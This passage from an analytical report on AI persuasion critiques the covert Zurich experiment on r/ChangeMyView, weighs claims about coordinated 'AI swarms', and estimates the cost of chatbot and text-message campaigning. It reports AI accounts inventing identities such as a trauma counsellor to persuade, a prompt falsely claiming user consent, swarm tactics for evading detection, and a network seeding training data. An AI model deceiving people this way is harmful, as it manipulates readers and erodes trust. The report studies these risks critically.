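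The researchers describe AI's success rates as three to six times the human baseline, and their figures support that ratio. However, they randomized only which kind of AI reply a post received and assigned no posts to a human comparison group. The baseline covers direct replies that ordinary members chose to write, and it counts a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion below them. It gives a hasty two-line reply the same weight as a carefully researched one, so AI may have beaten the average commenter partly because all its replies were full attempts to persuade.

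The comparison with experts is more convincing for this reason, and both generic and personalized AI did very well in it. The researchers also found that replying quickly did not explain AI's advantage. But people chose which discussions to join, while the AI accounts replied to whatever passed the filter, and it is hard to say which side this favoured.

The deleted posts are a bigger problem, because they made up 55 per cent of the sample. If people who delete their posts are less willing to change their minds, excluding those posts makes AI look more persuasive than it was. The researchers do not say whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline.

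By a rough calculation, counting the deleted posts could more than halve AI's success rate. If the three conditions were about the same size, AI earned a delta on 14.6 per cent of the 478 remaining posts, or about 70 posts. If it earned none on the 583 deleted posts, its success rate across all 1,061 was 6.6 per cent, about two and a half times the human baseline of 2.7 per cent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments for the whole project, or 7.7 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because an account could comment more than once in a discussion. Still, both calculations suggest that AI did better than the typical commenter, but perhaps by less than the researchers claimed.

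Choosing the best of 16 drafts presumably also helped the AI, since a person normally posts the first thing they write. This matters little for judging the danger, because a propagandist could also select from many drafts at low cost. But the results describe a system that writes and selects drafts, rather than a model's reply to a single request.

A delta is also a poor substitute for the before-and-after ratings in the survey experiments. The poster awards it in public, it doesn't show how far their view moved, and nobody asks them again a month later whether the change lasted. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, warns that these belief changes are not all equal.

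The success rates also do not show what would have happened without AI. *ARGUS* (2026) analyses discussions from 2013 to 2015, in which posts averaged 50 comments and 0.57 deltas. Some posters who gave a delta to an AI account might otherwise have given one to a person who made the same point later. AI's 18 per cent success rate is therefore not the net share of posters it persuaded. To estimate that share, the researchers would have had to leave a random set of posts without AI comments and compare the final views of the two groups of posters.

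The setting favoured persuasion too. Everyone who posted had asked for counterarguments, and *Change My View?* notes that the forum attracts people who want to debate in good faith and has relatively few posts on polarizing political topics. A campaign would soon run out of such people, since the *ARGUS* figures imply about 640 discussions a month in that period. An AI system that answered all of them and succeeded in 18 per cent would earn about 115 deltas a month.

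Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, point out that the researchers did not control for bots, so some of the posters the AI persuaded may have been AI themselves.

### Claims to experience that nobody had

The AI accounts could also invent a life story to suit the argument, an advantage that an honest person lacks. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of them. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic past, in 43 per cent of these comments. They appealed to personal experience in 65 per cent and to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 75 per cent. Earlier research cited in the paper found that human comments on the forum usually contain no claim to authority.

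The invented identities make it harder to tell what persuaded people. Someone who gave a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may have trusted the counsellor more than the argument. In the experiments with debaters, human persuaders who relied on stories did no better than those who relied on information, but their stories did not have to fit the listener's situation perfectly. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas.

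They didn't recalculate the success rates either, and no one else appears to have published a reanalysis. Outsiders could not fully check the results because the released comments are not labeled by model or experimental condition. The researchers withdrew the work before peer review. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that covert AI can persuade people who want to hear counterarguments, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

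### How moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the AI accounts in March 2025, after collecting their data, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The CMV Mod Team reported in *META* (2025) that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. The moderators complained to the university that the researchers had replaced the values-based arguments in the approved plan with personalized ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

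The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Their instructions to the model that guessed users' personal details also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to the text quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

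The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first defended publication, saying the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. They apologized and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

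### Reddit caught accounts that its users missed

The researchers report that no one on the forum ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the accounts' comments. But Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62 per cent), by Alpert and Adams' count, and the moderators listed the 13 that were still active when they told the community about the experiment. Alpert and Adams say the order of events is confused, but a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. The number of removals is consistent with that statement.

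It isn't clear how long each account lasted or why it was removed. Reddit may have detected the accounts by their behavior without recognizing the text as AI-generated. Even so, the removals suggest that a covert campaign can pass as human to readers and still have most of its accounts removed by the platform. This would do more harm to a campaign whose accounts need to build followers and a reputation than to one that only needs a reply to stay up for a few hours.

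### Whether covert accounts have moved publics

Influence operations try to reach people who did not ask for an argument. The human-run Russian accounts of 2016 barely reached most of those people and had no detectable effect on attitudes or voting. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) recount in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the accounts' content. They add that the Internet Research Agency, which ran the accounts, also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so it may not have failed completely.

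The first operations to use language models seem to have done no better. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 Reuters report on five attempts at deception that OpenAI said it had stopped. They note that operators have used language models to write comments and create fake personas, but that such campaigns can still fail to gain traction. But the 2024 operations used much weaker models than those available now.

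AI companies are well placed to find such operations because they can see what customers ask a model to write, but measuring the effect is harder for them. They may be able to count a post's views and replies on a public platform, but some of those could come from other fake accounts, and some replies may mock the post. Low engagement is more informative than high engagement, because a post that hardly anyone sees can't change many minds directly.

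The operations that companies catch may also be the clumsy ones. An operator who wrote better instructions, or ran an open model on their own computers, would not appear in a company's records. A list of failed operations therefore doesn't prove that covert AI persuasion doesn't work. But the possibility of undetected operations isn't evidence that any succeeded, and large changes in public opinion caused by covert accounts would probably leave some trace in polls or voting.

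Schroeder and colleagues say that AI-supported election interference is "no longer hypothetical" and mention deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. These cases show that people used AI to try to influence elections, but not how many voters believed the fakes or changed their vote because of them.

Engagement is the wrong measure for at least one kind of influence operation. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are mainly meant to be collected as training data for language models. If the tactic works, people who never visit the sites could see the same claims in a chatbot's answers.

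### Swarms and a false appearance of consensus

Schroeder and colleagues are most worried about AI accounts that work together. They argue that coordinated accounts could make a view look far more popular than it is, and that people would move towards the apparent majority without any single account having to win an argument. *Science* published a version of their paper in 2026.

They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

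- keep persistent identities and memories,
- pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

Older botnets were easier to detect because their accounts behaved alike, often posting the same text at the same times. AI agents in a swarm could each have their own writing style, opinions on other subjects and daily routine. One agent could join a local football forum, post about football for months, and mention a politician only occasionally.

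Many covert operations do not meet this definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, separates swarms from automated botnets, from fake personas that people largely direct, and from campaigns in which people use AI only to write. Swarms at the far end of its scale change their own intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves. The Zurich accounts were not a swarm either, since they had no shared position to promote and a researcher checked every comment.

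A false consensus works by making one source look like many. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and considers it 1.2 times as likely that a stranger would vouch for it if it were true. If k strangers vouch for it independently, the reader's odds should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × 1.2^k

If ten strangers wrote the comments, the odds rise from 1 to about 6.2, and the reader should be 86 per cent confident. But if one operator wrote all ten, they provide no more evidence than a single comment, and confidence should rise only to 55 per cent. The reader in this example reasons correctly and is misled only about how many people wrote the comments.

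Covert accounts avoid one of the main obstacles to AI persuasion, because people only have to scroll past comments rather than talk to a chatbot for a quarter of an hour. However, the fake accounts must make up a noticeable share of what a person sees. In a discussion where 20 of 50 comments favour a policy, ten fake comments are enough to make support look evenly split. In a national debate with a million comments and the same division, it would take 200,000. At the Zurich accounts' average of 52 comments each, that is about 3,800 accounts, plus replacements for those that platforms remove. Schroeder and colleagues think a single operator could run thousands of personas, so an operation of this size may be feasible, but small communities are much easier targets.

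### What evidence the swarm argument has

The paper contains no new data, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe may or may not happen. Language models can write convincing posts, hold a consistent persona and coordinate with each other. There is better evidence for these abilities than for an effect on society, and no study the paper cites shows whether thousands of these models could change a population's opinions.

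The central psychological claim is that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. The 2025 version gives no source for this, and it seems at odds with the conversation experiments, in which people usually changed their minds because of information. The two findings can both be true, because participants in those experiments talked to one persuader and never saw what other people thought. People may well follow the crowd when they scroll and follow the evidence when someone answers their questions. But Schroeder and colleagues' main laboratory example, the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, is about arguments, so it can't show how strong the effect of a false crowd is.

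They also expect AI to overcome the cost, slow pace and limited experimentation of human operations like the Russian one. A swarm could post many versions of a message, see which does best and spread the winner, perhaps in millions of small tests. This assumes that the swarm already has an audience. If 2 per cent of viewers like one version of a post and 2.5 per cent like another, the operator needs about 14,000 views of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Cleverer methods could reduce that number, but an operator whose accounts have no followers would still learn very little. Likes also don't necessarily show that a post persuaded anyone.

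Schroeder and colleagues make a stronger argument about competition between campaigns. Rival campaigns with similar AI may cancel each other out, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could counteract malicious ones. Platforms often reward content that provokes outrage or fear, and honest groups cannot pretend to be a crowd without becoming dishonest. The side willing to deceive therefore has an advantage even if everyone has the same models. The size of that advantage depends on how well platforms detect coordination, which is why Schroeder and colleagues want continuous monitoring for suspicious patterns and stronger ways for users to prove they are human while staying anonymous.

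Covert accounts could do harm even if they changed no opinions, by making people doubt that anyone online is real. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome exposure for this reason. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). If many members left, the loss could easily outweigh the 137 changed views. No one seems to have measured this loss, but a study could start with the forum's public records of posts and deltas from before and after April 2025.

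Researchers could test the false-consensus mechanism without deceiving a real community. They could ask volunteers to use a mock social media feed and randomly vary how many accounts support a claim, while keeping the arguments the same. If ten accounts changed opinions much more than one account making all the same points, the apparent number of supporters would be having an effect beyond that of the arguments. Researchers could also tell some of the volunteers that many of the accounts might be fake, to measure how much of the effect remains when people are suspicious.

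## Getting people to talk to a political chatbot

Covert accounts can comment in discussions that people are already reading. A campaign that wants to hold whole conversations has to find people willing to start one, and most ignore the invitation. Chen and colleagues measured the cost of finding willing people by advertising a chatbot to Americans in early 2025.

### The price of a conversation

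Over five days in February, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to an AI chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68 on average, including about five cents for computing.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost per person persuaded by assuming that these conversations would work as well as those in their first survey experiment, which still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. That is a net 5 people persuaded per 100 conversations, so at $3.68 per conversation, each person persuaded costs about $74.

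In March they tried again, this time offering a $1 gift card. They spent $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on cards and got 102 conversations, or $2.64 each including computing. That lowers the cost to $53 per person. Recruiting people through Prolific was cheaper, at $2.39 per conversation and $48 per person.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading people with YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners told them that 1,000 showings cost about $50 in the 2024 election season, or five cents each. They assumed that the advertisement would persuade a net one in every 2,000 people who saw it, which gives a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

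They call these figures costs per vote, but their experiments measured support for policies. Someone who comes to support cheaper tuition for immigrants in the country illegally may still vote for the same candidate.

### The assumption that makes chatbots look cheaper

Chatbots had a price advantage over the video advertisement only because Chen and colleagues credited the advertisement with 1 per cent of the effect it had in their survey experiment and the chatbot with 100 per cent.

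The 1 per cent comes from a study that asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect on survey participants would remain a day later if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement instead. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

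The sum is easy to redo with other answers:

cost per net persuaded person = cost per contact ÷ (0.05 × share of the survey effect that survives)

At five cents a showing, the cost for video advertisements is $1 divided by the surviving share, or about $7 using the median expert's figure of 14 per cent.

| Method | Cost per contact | Share of survey effect assumed | Net people persuaded per 100 contacts | Cost per net persuaded person |
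|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 100% | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 100% | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement, lowest expert answer | $0.05 | 1% | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video advertisement, median expert answer | $0.05 | 14% | 0.7 | $7 |

Based on the median answer, video advertisements are about seven to ten times cheaper than chatbots. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements lose about 98 per cent or more of their effect outside the survey. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising, which Google's figures put at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings. At those prices, an advertisement that kept just 1 per cent of its effect would cost between $5 and $16 per person persuaded.

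It is reasonable to discount advertisements more heavily than chatbots, because a viewer can look away from a video, while someone who types a message to a chatbot is paying at least some attention. But it is hard to justify no discount at all for chatbots. The typical participant in the survey experiments wrote four messages, totalling roughly 90 to 100 words, whereas the Meta figures count anyone who wrote one message. Chen and colleagues also found in the transcripts that people on Prolific were more willing to engage than people who came from Meta. If the chatbot kept half of its survey effect, its cost would double to between $96 and $147.

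The field experiments by Kalla and Broockman are one reason to expect little from advertisements. They give equal reason to expect little from chatbots, since most of the experiments tested personal contact.

Better models narrow the gap without closing it. Even the $32–49 per person that Chen and colleagues' later immigration experiment would imply is more than four times the $7 for advertisements. The journal version of the original paper, which appeared in 2026, has nearly the same range as before, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

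The comparison of $48–74 with $100 therefore doesn't show that AI has made persuasion cheaper. Advertisements may still not be better value, because the 14 per cent figure is the middle of 12 informed guesses.

### One conversation per hundred people

Even with unlimited money, a campaign would run short of people willing to talk to its chatbot. In the paid Meta trial, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, or 0.9 per cent, wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues applied that rate to 130 million people, about half of American adults. This gives 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 people persuaded, for about $4 million at the trial's prices.

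They consider this a possible upper limit, since people respond better to a university than to other advertisers. Prolific is cheaper, but it had only around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people, and Chen and colleagues expected 21,000 of them to change their minds. Under their cautious assumption about video, that is 50 per 100,000 people reached, only slightly more than the chatbot's 44. Under the median expert's estimate, the video would persuade 700 per 100,000, or 16 times as many as the chatbot. The cautious assumption made chatbots look cheap, so rejecting it strengthens the case that they are hard to scale.

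### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

During the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns tried to start AI conversations with voters by text message. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and policy positions, and the AI answers voters from that material. Some vendors use a second AI system to check each reply before it goes out. The campaign receives the full transcripts, and one vendor, Convos, also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign).

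Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people talked with his chatbot. Vector Political, a firm that works for Democrats, said it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. These rates, 1.7 and 1.2 per cent, are close to the rate Chen and colleagues got by offering strangers a dollar.

The figures come from the campaign and the firm, and it isn't clear what each counts as a conversation. In July, KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reported that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to such texts. At that rate, the 2.5 million texts Vector Political had sent by then would have brought at least 125,000 responses, but the firm counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Many of the other people who responded presumably just asked the campaign to stop.

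The length of a text conversation can overstate how much time someone spends on it, because they may be doing other things between messages. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told CBS News that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply stay for at least an hour. KERA News gives the same percentages for people who exchange ten or more texts.

Texting is cheap, which partly makes up for the low response. KPBS's *The new robocall* (2024) put the price at a few cents per message. At three cents, a conversation would cost about $2.60 at Vector Political's response rate and about $1.80 at Parsi's, including computing but not the vendor's fee. If these conversations persuaded a net 5 people in 100, the cost would be roughly $35–52 per person persuaded, a little below Chen and colleagues' range. Parsi would have gained 20 supporters, and all of Vector Political's clients together about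 1,750.

Even that may be generous, because campaign chatbots don't write the way the most persuasive chatbots in experiments do. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told KERA News that long political texts are finished. His company advises campaigns to have their bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its advantage over debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. Campaigns that keep messages short to get people to answer may therefore lose much of what made AI so persuasive.

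Vector Political says it trained its AI to listen sympathetically, as deep canvassers do. *Deep canvassing using AI* tested this kind of AI conversation in an experiment with 1,111 Americans. The conversation increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15 standard deviations and reduced prejudice against immigrants by 0.13. If the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, that would be a shift of 3 to 4 points, which is a modest effect among people who had agreed to take part.

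Campaigns may get more from a chatbot's transcripts than from its persuasion. Parsi used his to find voters who strongly disagreed with him, then phoned those voters himself. Transcripts are less useful for finding persuadable voters, which Working America did, because a score for how much someone likes a candidate doesn't show whether they would change their mind.

### No published test of the effect on voters

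None of these campaigns or firms appears to have published a controlled evaluation of its chatbots since the vote on 3 November. The first assessments of AI in the midterms covered other uses. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that groups spent at least $187 million on AI-made ads, over 90 per cent of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists it quotes thought the ads had made little difference, but that is opinion, and the losses don't show that the ads failed, since the candidates might have done worse without them. CITP's post-election audit examined ChatGPT's answers, not campaign chatbots.

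A firm like Vector Political could not realistically run the field experiment described earlier, which compares everyone invited with everyone not invited. At the firm's response rate, and with a net 5 people persuaded per 100 conversations, the experiment would need about 11.5 million people in each group, far more than the firm texted.

The firm could feasibly randomize only the people who reply, giving the control group an agent that just explains how to vote. It would need about 3,200 completed surveys to detect a 5-point difference, so 9 per cent of the 35,000 people would have to complete one. This would show whether the conversations work, though only for the unusual people who answer campaign texts.

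### What people think of campaigns that use AI

A campaign that texts 3 million people also makes an impression on the 99 per cent who don't start a conversation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied that impression in an experiment with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Participants named an issue that mattered to them and then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The description varied at random in whether a person or an AI chatbot would talk to them and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

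The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | AI instead of a person, US | AI instead of a person, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.18 (could be chance) | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
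| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

People disliked AI outreach and thought worse of the organization behind it, but they said they were just as willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI to make persuasion look even worse, but they found no such effect in either country. In the UK, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade partly overlapped.

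People's answers about an imagined invitation don't reliably predict how many will accept a real one. Average willingness was 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, only a little below the middle of the scale, but about one text in a hundred leads to a conversation. The result is more useful for comparing AI with human volunteers, and it gives no sign that AI would get far fewer conversations than volunteers sending the same texts.

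AI might attract some people who avoid human canvassers. In the UK, participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to AI than other participants were. The American result was in the same direction but could be due to chance. Jessica Alter, co-founder of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats use technology, told CBS News that some voters who don't want an organizer at their door will talk to a chatbot.

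A campaign could still lose more supporters through damage to its reputation than it gains from the conversations. Suppose Vector Political's conversations won over 1,750 people. If AI texts also put off 3,000 would-be supporters, or one in every 1,000 of 3 million recipients, the campaigns would lose more people than they gained. Nobody has shown that disapproval of AI texts loses votes, and many recipients never learn that AI is involved. But an evaluation that follows only the people who chat would not detect such a loss.

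### Whether an AI label weakens the argument

Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make the conversation less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot introduced itself as an AI to some participants and as a person to others. Its effect on the two groups differed by 0.00 points on the five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.018 points five weeks later. The margin of error on the first difference is about 0.065 points, so the label could have changed the total effect of 0.363 points by at most about 18 per cent in either direction. Chen and colleagues cite three other studies that also found little or no effect from such labels.

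This makes labels a weak defence against persuasion, though people may want them for other reasons, such as deciding whom to confide in when the campaign can read everything they write. Santalucia described a woman who talked to an AI agent that had identified itself at the start as a digital assistant. After more than half an hour, she told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone.

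According to KERA News, campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose in their first message that they are using a virtual assistant, but most states have no such rule. Disclosure can also be vague. When CBS News tried a Convos demonstration, the bot opened by calling itself "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which could easily mean a person. It called itself a digital assistant only when the reporter asked.

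Labelling a chatbot with its sponsor may matter more than labelling it as an AI. In the experiment on perceived bias described earlier, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people read that it favoured the other party. A campaign's chatbot can hardly avoid giving that impression, because it has to name the candidate it works for.

### What could bring in more people

Payment increases the number of conversations but also attracts people who only want the money. About 1.2 per cent of people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement offering payment wrote to the chatbot, compared with 0.4 per cent of the accounts reached by the advertisement that offered none. But in 59 per cent of the paid conversations the user wrote nothing, and at least 66 people claimed a gift card anyway. If the researchers had paid only people who wrote something, each conversation would have cost about $2, or $40 per person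 persuaded, though some people would presumably have typed one line just to collect the $1 payment.

**Messaging apps** let a campaign reach people where they already chat. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a bot that tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people by choosing among prewritten messages. The work collected over 5,000 survey responses on Facebook Messenger in 2023. University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments* calls it a promising model for political outreach and says attitudes moved even though people knew they were talking to a bot.

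The published results are less clear. The estimated effects were positive after statistical adjustment, but dropout rates differed between the groups. If people who objected to the message were the most likely to leave, the remaining participants would look more persuaded than the full group was. Offer-Westort and colleagues also calculated the range of effects that the missing answers would allow, which includes zero. Any test of chatbots outside paid surveys will face the same problem, because people who dislike the conversation can stop answering.

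Alter told KERA News that political texts were effective until campaigns overused them, and a woman in Cleveland described getting as many as five a day. AI makes each conversation cheaper, which gives every campaign a reason to send more invitations to talk to a chatbot, so the response rate to those may fall too.

**Voice chatbots** might suit people who don't like typing. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that in 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, became the first to use a conversational AI robocaller. However, KPBS notes that federal rules bar campaigns from making robocalls to mobile phones, and many voters no longer have a landline. Campaigns can text mobile phones because a person starts each exchange.

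Speech would also slow AI down. At around 150 words a minute, the 294-word reply that AI typically wrote in the debater experiments would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. We can't tell from the text experiments whether a warm voice would make up for the lost information.

Longer relationships would spread the cost of finding each user over many conversations. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form parasocial relationships with them, one-sided attachments like those some fans feel towards celebrities. They did not test this, and they warn that long-term use would be expensive. Computing is a small part of that expense, since a weekly chat for three months would cost about 65 cents per user at five cents a conversation. Keeping people interested in a campaign's chatbot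 is harder when they already have a general assistant that answers political questions and much else. If half of the remaining users dropped out every week, a campaign that began with 1,000 would have about 60 left after four weeks.
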